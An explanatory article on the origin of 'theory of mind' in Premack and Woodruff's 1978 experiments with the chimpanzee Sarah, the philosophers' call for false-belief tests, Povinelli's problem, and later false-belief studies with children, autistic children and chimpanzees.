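# Premack and Woodruff's 1978 chimpanzee paper and the origin of "theory of mind"

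## What did Premack and Woodruff ask, and what did Sarah do?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as wanting, knowing and believing, to oneself and others, and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have looked for it in children and apes, and researchers now look for it in language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In a review of the animal research, Krupenye and Call (2020) trace the term to Premack and Woodruff (1978), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* titled "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" David Premack was a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Guy Woodruff worked at the university's primate facility in Honey Brook. Most of their evidence came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who watched short films of people in difficulty and picked photographs to go with them.

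For Premack and Woodruff, having a theory of mind meant imputing mental states both to oneself and to other individuals. They called this a theory for two reasons. First, nobody can observe a want or a belief directly, so people have to infer it. Second, people can use these inferences to predict behavior, especially the behavior of others. For example, if a man wants a banana, we can predict that he will keep trying to reach it.

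Premack and Woodruff asked only whether a chimpanzee imputes any mental states at all, which is less than the word "theory" may suggest. They did not ask whether the animal's theory is accurate, or whether it covers everything that people attribute to one another. They thought people attribute purpose most widely, with belief, knowledge, doubt, guessing and pretending not far behind. They also set aside nested cases such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", remarking that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

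### Sarah

Sarah was born in Africa and came to the laboratory before she was a year old. Between the ages of about four and a half and six and a half, she learned a simplified visual language in which pieces of coloured plastic stood for words. Premack (1972), in *Teaching Language to an Ape*, put her reading and writing vocabulary at about 130 words. By the time of the films she was fourteen and had spent ten years doing cognitive tests five days a week, including reassembling objects and working out causes. She had also watched a lot of commercial television, which probably helped her understand filmed scenes. Few chimpanzees have had an education like this, so Sarah's results may not apply to chimpanzees in general.

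Sarah moved to a research centre at Ohio State University in 1987, when Premack and his wife stopped working with chimpanzees, according to WordDisk's *Sarah (chimpanzee)*. Her last home was Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana. *Finding Sarah* (Olson and Montgomery, 2017) describes a 2016 visit there by Olson, who had trained her when he was an undergraduate in the late 1960s. She seemed to remember him and remembered how the old tests worked, but gave no sign of knowing the five plastic tokens for nouns that he tried.

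### From solving problems to watching them

The films grew out of experiments by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler half a century earlier. He put food where his chimpanzees could not reach it, overhead, outside the mesh or locked in a box, and found that they nearly always used whatever was lying around the cage to get it. Such tests measure what an ape knows about boxes and sticks. Premack and Woodruff wanted to find out what an ape knows about somebody else's wants and knowledge, so they filmed a person facing the same kind of problem and asked Sarah how he would solve it.

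Premack and Woodruff made four thirty-second films of a man in a cage like Sarah's trying to get some bananas. In one film the bananas hung from the ceiling. In another they lay outside the cage, too far away to reach. In a third a box inside the cage blocked his arm, and in the last the box was full of heavy cement blocks. For each film there was a photograph of the man solving the problem, by stepping onto a box, reaching out with a rod, pushing the box aside, or taking the blocks out.

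The trainer played a film, held it on the last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room so that he could not influence her choice. She took the photographs out, put the one she chose in a set place beside the television and rang a bell. The trainer came back, wrote down her choice and told her whether she was right, in the tone people use with a small child. At the end of the session, she got yogurt, fruit or another favourite food.

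Sarah saw each film six times and chose correctly on 21 of the 24 trials. By guessing, she would do that well about once in seven thousand attempts. She was right every time on three of the films. All her errors came on the film with the box full of blocks, where she was wrong on the first three trials and right on the last three. She seems to have learned from the trainer's feedback on that film, and Premack and Woodruff allow that she could have, but this would not explain the films on which she made no errors. They guess that she made the errors because a chimpanzee is so strong that she may not see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. Köhler's apes had mostly failed at the same problem.

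### What the score could mean

The most mundane explanation is physical matching, in which Sarah picks the photograph that shares objects with the film. Premack and Woodruff dismissed it because the man, bananas, blocks, sticks, rope and box appear in every scene, so the presence of an object cannot identify the right answer. Nor can the man's posture, which distinguishes only one problem from the other three. Twenty years later, in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1998) pointed out that when the bananas lay out of reach beyond the bars, a horizontal stick was prominent in both the last frame of the film and the correct photograph. Sarah could have matched the two by the stick's prominence, even though sticks appeared in every scene, but this would explain her choice for only one of the four films.

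Association, a learned link between things that have occurred together, is harder to rule out. On this account, Sarah recognises an unfinished sequence and picks the picture that finishes it, without thinking about the man's mind. She had never used a box or a stick to fetch a banana, but she had stretched for things she could not reach and climbed on structures in her cage to get at objects on the ceiling. An associationist will say that the films were similar enough to these experiences for the old links to carry over.

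Premack and Woodruff thought explanations based on association fail completely for language, because people understand sentences whose structure they have never met before. They conceded that they could not make the same argument about the banana problems, since nobody has a grammar of problem solving that would show which sequences are really new. They said they would give other grounds for rejecting association later, but much of what follows on this point describes experiments still to come.

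Another explanation, which Premack and Woodruff called empathy, is that Sarah puts herself in the man's place and chooses what she would do there. This is close to their own view, because she must still see that the man wants the bananas before she can adopt his purpose. But she need not infer anything about what he knows, and they described this account as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. They proposed instead that Sarah assumes both that the man wants the bananas and that he knows how to get them.

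The two accounts predict different things when the actor changes. If Sarah is only working out what she would do, her choices should be the same no matter who is in the film.

### The cage, the heater, the phonograph and the hose

Before testing that, they added problems that didn't involve food. Sarah now saw four scenes in which an actor struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out (glancing at it wryly and kicking it), tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or tried to wash a dirty floor with a hose not properly attached to the tap. The photographs showed a key, a burning paper cone of the kind the staff used to light the heater, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose.

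Sarah made no errors. Premack and Woodruff discounted the hose and the cord because she could have matched them by appearance, but a key does not look like a man rattling the bars of a cage. They then made the photographs much harder to tell apart. The photographs now showed the key intact, twisted or broken; the hose or cord attached, unattached, or attached but cut through; and the paper unlit, burning or burnt out. Sarah made one error, choosing the twisted key. They blamed the photography, because they had shrunk the prints to save money and the twist was hard to see.

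The main text gives one error in twelve choices, but a list of errata on the last page changes twelve to eight. Seven right out of eight is still better than chance, but if Sarah was choosing between two pictures at a time, a guesser would do at least as well about once in twenty-eight attempts. The commentators whose responses were printed with the article had seen only the uncorrected text. In *Science* the same year, Premack and Woodruff summarized the wider set of results by saying that Sarah had chosen consistently well on seven of eight problems.

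This series is mainly evidence against the cruder explanations. Sarah could not have solved it by choosing familiar sights, because unlit and burnt-out wicks were as familiar to her as burning ones. She had also never lit the heater or plugged in the phonograph herself. She had only watched from her cage as the trainers did such things in their daily routine, and no one had drawn her attention to the step that mattered.

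Watching is enough to form an association, however. Heyes points out that Sarah may have linked the heater with the red-orange colour of fire, which would lead her to prefer the burning paper to the other two however she understood the shivering man. A similar association could explain her choice of a key for a locked door. Premack and Woodruff took the series mainly as evidence that Sarah had a broad idea of what a problem is and fairly detailed knowledge of physical things. This gave them a useful foundation, but it did not yet concern her understanding of minds.

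### Keith and Bill

Sarah might have been choosing what the actor would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see happen to him. To help distinguish these possibilities, Premack and Woodruff made eight new films on the banana themes with two actors. One was Keith, her favourite trainer, and the other, whom they call Bill, was an acquaintance for whom she had shown no affection. Each film now came with a "good" photograph, in which the actor solved his problem, and a "bad" one. The bad photographs showed the actor with a rod too short to reach the food, putting his foot through the box, falling over it, or lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. The trainer approved of whatever she chose, so she could not learn the answers from him.

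Sarah chose the good photograph for Keith eight times out of eight. For Bill she chose it twice out of eight.

Sarah could have produced this result by choosing pictures she liked, regardless of the films, so Premack and Woodruff ran two follow-ups to check. In one, they added a third photograph showing a mishap unrelated to the problem in the film. Sarah picked the good outcome seven times out of eight for Keith and once out of eight for Bill. But three of the seven mishaps she picked for Bill were unrelated to the problem, so her liking for certain pictures did affect her choices somewhat. She favoured the pictures of the man under the cement blocks and the man with the short rod.

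For the other follow-up, Premack and Woodruff used only the Bill films and offered two mishaps that were about equally popular with Sarah. She chose a mishap on ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten were relevant to the film. The control was crude, as they admit, and a relevant mishap may also look more like its film than an irrelevant one. Even so, the whole pattern is hard to explain by a preference for particular pictures.

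The empathy account does badly here. If Sarah were choosing what she herself would do, she would not have Bill fall over a box. Premack and Woodruff considered whether she might instead think Bill incompetent and be predicting his failures, and found that even less likely than the idea that she was choosing what she would like to see. (They add, in her defence, that nobody knows whether she would have done these things to the real Bill.)

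The result also makes the banana films harder to interpret, because Keith was the actor in those too. If Sarah picks happy endings for Keith because she is fond of him, her score of 21 out of 24 may reflect what she wished for him rather than what she expected him to do. To wish that he would get the banana, she would have to see that he wanted it, but she wouldn't need an opinion about whether he knew how to get it.

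### The woman and the girl

Premack and Woodruff tested the question of knowledge separately. They showed Sarah two people facing the same task, one who would be expected to know how to do it and one who would not, to see whether she expected different things of them. The actors were a woman and a four-year-old girl, both strangers to Sarah, and each did six tasks. In the memory task, for instance, the actor watched a trainer put an apple under one of three containers, and the photographs showed the actor pointing to the right container or to a wrong one.

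Sarah chose the correct photograph on ten of twelve trials, five for the woman and five for the girl. She might have treated them alike because she does not attribute different knowledge to different people. It could equally be because she knew too little about children, having had almost no contact with them and none in recent years. A worse flaw was that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, as Premack and Woodruff remembered afterwards. A chimpanzee who knew exactly what children know should therefore have given the same answers for the girl as for the woman. Premack and Woodruff jokingly suggested that Sarah had assessed both of them accurately.

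No other finished film experiment dealt with knowledge or belief, though the article describes many designs for such experiments. In one, which Premack and Woodruff had not yet used, Sarah would watch a film of an observer watching another film, in which a prisoner hunts through a pile of keys while a lion edges closer. Sarah would know whether the observer liked the prisoner, and would have to pick the ending he would choose. This was meant to make clear what the test measured, since the right answer would depend on the observer's attitude and not on how cages and keys work. Another programme, already under way, tested whether she could tell guessing from knowing across scenes that had nothing visible in common: a rat hesitating at a fork in a maze, a man drawing marbles from an opaque urn, and a judge who gets only a glimpse of a face.

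Premack and Woodruff had also begun work on deception with four young chimpanzees. They tried it with Sarah too, using a trainer whose role was to mislead her and keep the food. After two or three meetings she was throwing sharp, hard objects at him under the mesh, and they stopped because they thought it too dangerous to continue. They could not tell whether she was angry that he was lying or just that he kept sending her to the wrong container.

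Near the start, Premack and Woodruff say that their experiments defend the thesis "more in principle than in fact", because they had done only a few. Towards the end they guess that further experiments will show inferences about motivation coming before inferences about knowledge, both across species and as children grow up. An ape might easily judge that a child will run to its mother while an adult goes looking for food, but have much more trouble judging that the adult will go about it competently, by unlocking a chest or putting a ladder in the right place. Premack and Woodruff also wonder whether the line between wanting and knowing is biologically deeper than textbook headings imply.

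### How strong was the evidence?

Their own data fit that guess quite well. Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, a review that reuses the 1978 title, say that the original study was really about whether chimpanzees understand human goals. They also note that even this claim met immediate doubts. They list several works suggesting that the results were artefacts of the experiment, including "Sarah's problems in comprehension", a 1978 commentary by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, who were also studying language in chimpanzees.

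Heyes gives the most careful sceptical reading. In her view, Sarah could have solved any one problem through familiarity, matching or an association she had already learned. But Heyes grants that no single explanation of this kind covers all the films, and she thought the experiments were apparently unique among primate studies in that respect. A sceptic therefore has to explain Sarah's score film by film, citing the stick in one and the colour of fire in another. That account is untidy, but after ten years of testing Sarah may well have had several strategies to use. After two decades of further work on topics such as imitation, mirrors and deception, Heyes still called the Sarah experiments "arguably the strongest evidence to date" of theory of mind in a nonhuman primate, though she concluded that the field as a whole had produced no convincing evidence.

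Premack too became more cautious about the conclusion that Sarah attributed mental states to the actor, and Heyes cites his publications from 1983 and 1988 for these reservations. He did not abandon the question, however. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes*, a philosophical essay from 2001, quotes a later restatement, according to which he and Woodruff had meant to ask whether apes, like humans, attribute states of mind to others and use them to predict and explain what others do. Explanation was an addition, since the 1978 definition mentioned only prediction. Sarah's photographs could not have tested explanation, because her choice of a picture of a key does not reveal why she thinks the man will use one.

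Premack and Woodruff also made an argument that does not depend on the scores. They held that inferring mental states from behaviour is primitive, and that it takes training to stop. Only a confused small child, or an adult trained to separate data from inference, would describe the first film as a man jumping up and down with his arm stretched towards some bananas, they thought, while everyone else would see a man who wants the bananas. Near the end of the article, they joked that the ape could only be a mentalist because "he is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist." The joke was aimed at behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour without reference to mental states.

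Heyes answered the joke seriously. Contrary to what it suggests, an animal without a theory of mind does not need some other, harder theory in its place. It can respond to what it sees, form associations and even draw inferences about postures and objects without asking why anyone behaves as they do. Nor has anyone measured which of the two approaches takes more intelligence. Even if mind-reading were simpler, one would still have to show that evolution had favoured the simpler process in this case.

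## Why did philosophers call for a test of false belief?

Some scholars whose responses were printed with Premack and Woodruff's article saw a flaw that better photographs could not fix. In the first banana film, both Sarah and the man know that the bananas are hanging from the ceiling. She can work out for herself how to get them down and choose the picture that shows it. Her prediction about the man will be right, but she will not have needed a belief about a belief, such as "he thinks the box is empty".

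In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) illustrate the flaw with an example. If A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B searching for food, A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. An ape that has watched food go into a container may make the same prediction by association.

To avoid this, an experimenter needs a case in which the subject and the other individual differ in what they take to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) explains that belief suits this purpose better than most mental states because a belief can be wrong. By contrast, nobody can know something that isn't true, and two animals competing for food usually want the same thing. In a false-belief test, the subject must predict how someone will act on a belief that the subject knows is wrong.

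The Encyclopedia credits this recommendation to three philosophers who responded to the article, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman. *A second look at automatic theory of mind*, a later paper on adults, also credits Dennett and Bennett but names Zenon Pylyshyn as the third. Such lists overstate how much the commentators agreed. Bennett never used the phrase "false belief" in his response, and his argument was about something else.

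### Two pots and a banana

The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2017) quotes Harman's proposal, the easiest to follow, in *Chimpanzee mind reading*. One chimpanzee, the subject, watches a second chimpanzee see a banana go into one of two opaque pots. An experimenter then moves the banana to the other pot while the second chimpanzee is distracted. Harman thought that if the subject expects the second chimpanzee to reach into the original pot, this would seem to show that the subject has a conception of mere belief, a state that may or may not match the facts.

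Suppose the banana starts in the left pot and ends up in the right one. The subject always sees the move, but the other ape may not. The subject could predict the other ape's action from its own knowledge, from the other ape's belief, or from a behaviour rule such as "agents search where they last saw the object", which uses observable facts alone.

| Basis of the subject's prediction | Other ape watched the move | Other ape missed the move |
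|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of where the banana is | Right pot | Right pot |
| What the other ape believes | Right pot | Left pot |
| The rule "agents search where they last saw the object" | Right pot | Left pot |

If the other ape watched the move, every method gives the same answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show which method the subject used. Sarah's films had this problem. If the other ape missed the move, a subject relying on its own knowledge will expect the other ape to reach into the correct pot, and will be wrong.

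The experimenter needs both versions. A subject that always expected others to go where the food was first put would pass when the other ape had missed the move, but fail when the other ape had watched. A subject might also understand only that the other ape doesn't know where the banana is now. It would then have no reason to expect one pot rather than the other, but with two pots it would still be right half the time, so a single success would be weak evidence that it understood false belief.

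A false-belief test also clarifies the empathy account, in which Sarah chose what she herself would do in the actor's place. If the subject considers what it would do given that it knows about the move, it will wrongly expect the other ape to reach to the right. To predict correctly, it has to consider what it would do if it had missed the move, which already means taking account of what the other ape missed.

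### Dennett and the puppet show

Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, took his example from a Punch and Judy show. Punch is about to push a box over a cliff, thinking that Judy is inside. The children in the audience squeal with delight because they saw her climb out while he wasn't looking. Neurodiving, a philosophy podcast that interviewed Dennett, traces the idea to an Italian puppet show he watched in 1964.

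In Dennett's version for chimpanzees, the apes see an experimenter open a locker full of bananas with a key and leave the key in box A. While the experimenter is away, another person, "Sneaky Pete", moves the key to box B. When the experimenter comes back, an ape that attributes beliefs should expect the experimenter to look in box A. Andrews's account in *Do Apes Read Minds* uses a banana instead of a key, but the logic is the same. According to Andrews, Dennett thought such a test would rule out explanations based on association, because the action the ape has to anticipate is fairly new to it. This is a stronger claim than Harman's "would seem to show". Dennett also saw that it would be difficult in practice to find out what the ape expects.

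When psychologists turned the idea into a test for children, they took the obvious approach and asked the children questions. Dennett was unhappy with the result. According to the podcast Neurodiving, he had concluded from the puppet show that experimenters could test whether someone keeps track of another's false belief, but that they should look for spontaneous behaviour, such as laughter, because answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists took up the first lesson and ignored the second. The podcast's hosts add that Dennett came to hate the concept of theory of mind.

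"Impossible" seems too strong, but asking a child a question does raise problems that listening for a squeal does not. Bloom and German point out that a child who hears "Where will Sally look?" has to understand that the question is about where she will look, not where she should. A child who misses this may give the wrong answer despite understanding what Sally believes. Laughter is also ambiguous. A child may laugh because Punch is mistaken or because a box is about to go over a cliff, and to tell these apart one would have to compare the same scene with Judy still in the box.

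### Bennett's objections

Bennett's remarks on Sarah also circulate under the title "Beliefs about beliefs", which has caused some confusion with Dennett's paper of the same name. They are the middle part of Bennett (1978), *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, and their proposals differ from Dennett's.

Bennett admired the research, but he thought that nobody could be sure what Sarah believed she was doing, and that any score is hard to interpret if the experimenters have to guess. For the experiments to work as planned, she had to take her task in the first films to be predicting what the man would do, and in the films with Keith and Bill to be expressing her own preference. In the planned film of an observer watching a film, she would have to predict again, while understanding that the observer was expressing a preference. "I'm not optimistic," Bennett wrote. He did not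 object that the experimenters were crediting Sarah with thoughts about what the trainer wanted, since her idea of the task can be described without assuming that she had such thoughts.

Bennett therefore wanted to do without a set task. First, the ape would get plenty of evidence that another agent shares her values and will cooperate with her. Then the experimenters would give her a coordination problem, where her best move depends on what the other agent will do. The way she pursued her own goals would show what she expected of him. He thought this would be far easier to interpret than a choice of photographs.

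He left the details to others, but one version is easy to imagine. Suppose two apes can open a food tray only by pulling on it together, and one of them has seen the food move from the left tray to the right while her partner was looking away. If she expects him to go to the left tray, she would do better to fetch him than to wait at the right one, which she can't open alone.

Bennett also wanted the experiments to test what Sarah thinks the man knows about a particular situation. Premack and Woodruff's films raised questions about general know-how, such as whether she thinks he knows that heaters have to be plugged in. (In the films, the phonograph was unplugged.) Bennett preferred to ask whether she thinks he knows that *this* heater is not plugged in, because experimenters can control her evidence about that. They could let her see someone turn a key while the man isn't looking, or sneak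 a box away after a screen has hidden it from him. In both cases the man will probably have a false belief, which helps explain why later writers grouped Bennett with Dennett and Harman. But Bennett valued these set-ups because they let an experimenter vary what Sarah knows about the man's knowledge, one feature at a time. He thought the results could provide "strong evidence" of beliefs about beliefs, but he presented his proposals as pointing to a possible kind of experiment, not as a finished test.

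### Can an ape understand wants without beliefs?

Bennett's most general objection was to Premack and Woodruff's guess that an ape understands what others want before it understands what they think. He objected to the empathy account for the same reason. It separates the man's purpose from his knowledge, which Bennett said was impossible if Sarah has only the man's behaviour to go on. Someone's behaviour shows what he wants only if we assume something about what he thinks, and vice versa. For example, a man who jumps up and down under some bananas shows that he wants them only if he has noticed them.

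Any desire can explain any behaviour if one is free to invent the belief that goes with it. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives the absurd example of an animal that screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. In practice, people avoid such explanations by tying beliefs to what the animal can perceive and by assuming that its basic desires stay fairly constant.

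By then Bennett also allowed for something close to the guess he had rejected. The psychologist Henry Wellman had reported that very young children explain behaviour with a concept of desire but none of belief. Bennett suggested that a two-year-old predicts what another person will do by combining what that person wants with what the child itself believes (the first row of the table). An ape that did the same would do well when the actor had the facts right and fail when he was mistaken. Premack and Woodruff's order of development could therefore be roughly correct, even though Bennett was right that nobody can interpret wants without assuming some beliefs.

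### A test or a definition?

Andrews warns against confusing two reasons for caring about false belief. The first is practical, since a false-belief test is a good way to find out whether someone attributes beliefs at all. Andrews reads Premack's later writings as giving this reason. The second concerns what the word "belief" means. For example, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have the concept of belief without the concepts of truth and falsity, so on his view anyone who cannot understand a false belief does not understand belief.

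Harman's example supports only the practical reason. It explains why a test with true beliefs cannot show whether an ape has an idea of belief. An ape that fails with the two pots might still have that idea, since it might have lost track of the banana or not noticed that the other ape was distracted. Bloom and German similarly argue that failure need not be informative, but that if a chimpanzee passed a false-belief test "it would be big news".

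### Povinelli's problem

Would it be? In the table, the behaviour rule gives the same answers as belief in both columns. An ape that passes both versions of Harman's test may think that the other ape believes the banana is in the left pot. Or it may have noticed that the other ape was facing the left pot when the banana went in and facing away when it moved, and expect animals to reach for food at the place where they last faced it. (The rule has to be about facing because "saw" is already a word for a mental state.)

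This is a case of Povinelli's problem, also called the logical problem. It is named after the primatologist Daniel Povinelli, who at first championed the idea that chimpanzees have a theory of mind and later became one of its best-known sceptics. Roche, in *Povinelli’s Problem and Introspection*, defines it as the problem of designing an experiment that can separate a mindreading hypothesis from its matching behaviour-reading hypothesis. In a mindreading hypothesis, the subject observes another's behaviour and surroundings, infers a mental state from them, and expects individuals in that state to act in a certain way. In the matching behaviour-reading hypothesis, the subject makes the same observations but predicts the action directly from them. For example, a child may expect her dog to run after a bone because she thinks the dog sees it, or because she has learned that the dog usually runs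 when its eyes are open and nothing stands between it and a bone.

Andrews describes why a false-belief test seemed able to rule out association. If two individuals behave differently in the same surroundings, the reasoning goes, an animal that relies on association cannot predict the difference, because the stimulus is the same for both. But the stimulus differs, because the subject could see that one ape was watching when the banana moved and the other was not. If nothing observable differed between them, the subject could not tell which one had the false belief. An ape following a behaviour rule could therefore use any evidence that an ape attributing the belief could use.

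The false-belief test is still useful because it rules out the possibility that the subject is relying on its own knowledge, which Sarah's films could not do. It also rules out simpler rules such as "agents go where the food is", but it cannot rule out the matching rule.

Heyes, who read Sarah's scores sceptically, proposed a way to avoid this problem when testing whether chimpanzees understand seeing, a simpler state than believing. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differed from a distance only in the colour of their frames. It would then have to predict what somebody else could see while wearing each pair. Because it had never watched anyone wearing goggles, it would have no existing rule about how such people behave.

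A sceptic could still object to the goggles test. The Encyclopedia reports an early objection by Andrews that the ape might learn only which goggles let a wearer do things. Another possible objection draws on Roche's argument. An animal might notice its own mental states and use them to predict what others will do, without attributing any mental states to them. It might learn that everything goes dark when it wears red-framed goggles, and so expect anyone wearing them to stumble around.

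### Is the simpler explanation the right one?

Bennett answered the behaviour rule with an argument about complexity. If Sarah could easily reach a prediction by thinking about what the man believed, but could otherwise reach it only by "an extremely complex inference", Bennett thought that was a reason to credit her with thoughts about the man's beliefs. He took this to be the serious point behind Premack and Woodruff's joke about apes and behaviourists. But he could not tell whether the argument applied to the banana films, because he didn't know enough about what information Sarah was using.

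The argument gives little support to Harman's two-pot test either, because "animals reach where they last faced the food" is no more complicated than a rule about what animals believe. Bennett's 1991 essay helps to explain what more one would need. If an animal calls out when a predator is near, its companions may run, search, freeze, climb or dig, depending on the state each is in. It is simpler to say that the caller wants them to believe a predator is nearby than that it has learned a separate connection for every case. But Bennett then noticed that all these responses keep the companions from being eaten, and the caller might want only that result.

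So Bennett changed the example to an imaginary object, a "Quark", which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. The responses now have no single result in common, but each makes sense for an animal that thinks there is a Quark nearby. Without such variety, Bennett saw no justification for saying that one animal wants to give another a belief, and he admitted that perhaps no real animal would ever meet this standard.

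The same reasoning suggests that one false-belief test should be weak evidence and a varied set much stronger evidence. An ape might predict that a mistaken rival will reach into the left-hand pot, guard it, lead an infant to it and ignore the right-hand pot. It might predict this whether the rival had been distracted, shut out or behind a screen. A single attributed belief would explain all these predictions, while explaining them by behaviour rules would require an ever longer list. The Encyclopedia mentions a related defence by Cameron Buckner, that tracking lines of gaze across so many conditions would be as demanding as theory of mind itself.

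Heyes thought arguments of this sort rest on "unsupportable assumptions about the role of parsimony in science". The rival explanation also need not be a long list of rules, because one abstract concept unrelated to minds might connect many situations. She argued that combining different kinds of evidence helps only if they rest on independent assumptions and favour theory of mind over the alternatives.

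However, sceptics cannot settle the question just by appealing to simplicity. Many researchers follow the rule that one should never credit an animal with a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Bennett had accepted this rule for years, but by 1991 he thought it reflected no deep truth. It may be good advice on Earth, where most minds happen to be fairly simple, but he allowed that it might be bad advice about chimpanzees. If two explanations predict different behaviour, researchers should look for the difference.

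Bennett was less sure what attributing a belief to an animal implies about its brain. Suppose an animal behaved in all the varied ways that would justify attributing a belief, but its brain turned out to produce this behaviour through thousands of separate mechanisms, none of them responsible for the whole pattern. Would we still say that it had the belief? Bennett was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?" On that view, an ape that followed a huge collection of behaviour rules could still have beliefs about beliefs. Those who think a belief must be a particular state of the brain would say it had none, however well it did with the pots.

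## What did false-belief tests find in children and apes?

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the philosophers' proposal into a test for children. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts away some chocolate, and his mother moves it while he is out playing. The child hearing the story knows where the chocolate is now and has to point to where Maxi will look for it. Bloom and German trace the design to the reasoning of Dennett and the other 1978 commentators. Wimmer and Perner called their paper "Beliefs about beliefs", the same title Dennett had used for his.

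Each child heard two such stories. According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. If the youngest children had been guessing between the two places, about a quarter of them would have got both stories right, so they must have had some reason for choosing the wrong one. When children aged four to six went wrong, they had forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting does not explain most of their errors.

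Wimmer and Perner continued the stories by having the character try either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Because he was wrong about where it was, his lie would accidentally send the rival to the right place. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also worked this out 85% of the time, whatever their age. This inference is harder than the first, so their success makes it less likely that they had merely pointed to where the object used to be.

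### Sally, Anne and autism

The best-known version of the test is a simplification made for autistic children. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble, then checks that the child has followed the story by asking where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning.

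Twenty autistic children took the test, along with 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 children with neither condition, who were mostly about four. All of them answered the checking questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 children with neither condition (85%) and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86%) passed, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) did. The autistic children had higher mental ages on average than the children with Down's syndrome, so general intellectual disability could not easily explain the difference. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs to others.

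Children might fail the Sally test for some reason other than trouble with false beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child does not have to think about anybody's mind. Older autistic children pass this test but still fail the one about Sally, which Bloom and German took as evidence that their problem concerns false beliefs.

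The four autistic children who passed the false-belief test in 1985 were harder to fit into the theory. According to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*, Baron-Cohen reported in 1989 that autistic children did worse than others on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, so those who passed the simpler test might still have a difficulty it did not reveal. Critics have since disputed the whole account. In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that important findings had failed to replicate, that results from different theory-of-mind tests often disagree, and that scores on them do not explain autistic traits. The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people are bad at understanding each other, a problem that a test cannot detect if only one side answers the questions.

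### Bloom and German's two objections

By 2000 there were hundreds of publications on the false-belief test, and Bloom and German had two reasons for thinking that psychologists should stop using it to decide who has a theory of mind.

Passing a false-belief test takes more than a theory of mind. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember two locations. The child also has to resist the usually reliable assumption that people get what they want. When experimenters make the question clearer or the real location less conspicuous, many three-year-olds pass, although such changes lower the passing age by only about six months to a year.

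Three-year-olds also fail similar tests that have nothing to do with belief, including Zaitchik's photograph test. In another test they fail, a marble goes into a box behind a screen, while an identical marble in front of the screen goes into a box and then into a basket. The experimenter asks where the marble behind the screen is. If a child gets this wrong because they cannot set aside the marble in front of the screen, the same weakness could explain a wrong answer about Sally.

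The other objection is that there is more to a theory of mind than passing this test. In a study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds saw someone put a toy on a high shelf, with their parent either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had not seen where it went. Two-year-olds also pretend, and copy what an adult was trying to do even when the adult failed. Bloom and German added that ordinary three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the test but are otherwise very different, so it is odd to say that both groups lack a theory of mind. They suspected that psychologists were obsessed with the test because it was the one measure of theory of mind that children were not very good at.

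Because the false-belief test makes so many demands, researchers went on to look for easier tests, for apes as well as for children.

### Deceiving a man in a mask

In 1979, Woodruff and Premack published the work on deception they had begun with four young chimpanzees. A chimpanzee saw where food was hidden but could not reach it, and a trainer who did not know where it was had to rely on the chimpanzee's behaviour to find it. A cooperative trainer gave the chimpanzee the food he found, while a competitive one, who wore a mask, kept it. The chimpanzees directed the cooperative trainer to the food but learned to withhold cues from the competitive one or mislead him. When only the trainer knew where the food was, they also learned to discount the competitive trainer's misleading signals.

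This looks like an attempt to give someone a false belief, but the chimpanzees could have learned by association to keep still, or point elsewhere, when the mask appeared, without any idea of what the man would think. They needed a lot of practice, and they always lost the food when they signaled honestly to the man in the mask. A chimpanzee that understood deception should have tried it early and been able to use it in a new situation with no mask to guide it.

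Evidence against theory of mind in apes accumulated for the next twenty years. In one well-known experiment by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, chimpanzees begged for food from people with buckets over their heads as readily as from people who could see them. By 1997 Call and Tomasello had concluded that chimpanzees do not understand the psychological states of others at all.

### Competing for food

Call and Tomasello changed their minds when they and Brian Hare stopped using tests that required chimpanzees to cooperate. Chimpanzees in the wild compete for food, and a low-ranking animal that takes a piece in front of a dominant one risks being attacked. In Hare, Call and Tomasello's experiment, which *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* summarises, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee entered a room from opposite sides. The room held two pieces of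 food, one visible to both animals and one hidden from the dominant by a screen. The subordinates chose to approach the hidden piece.

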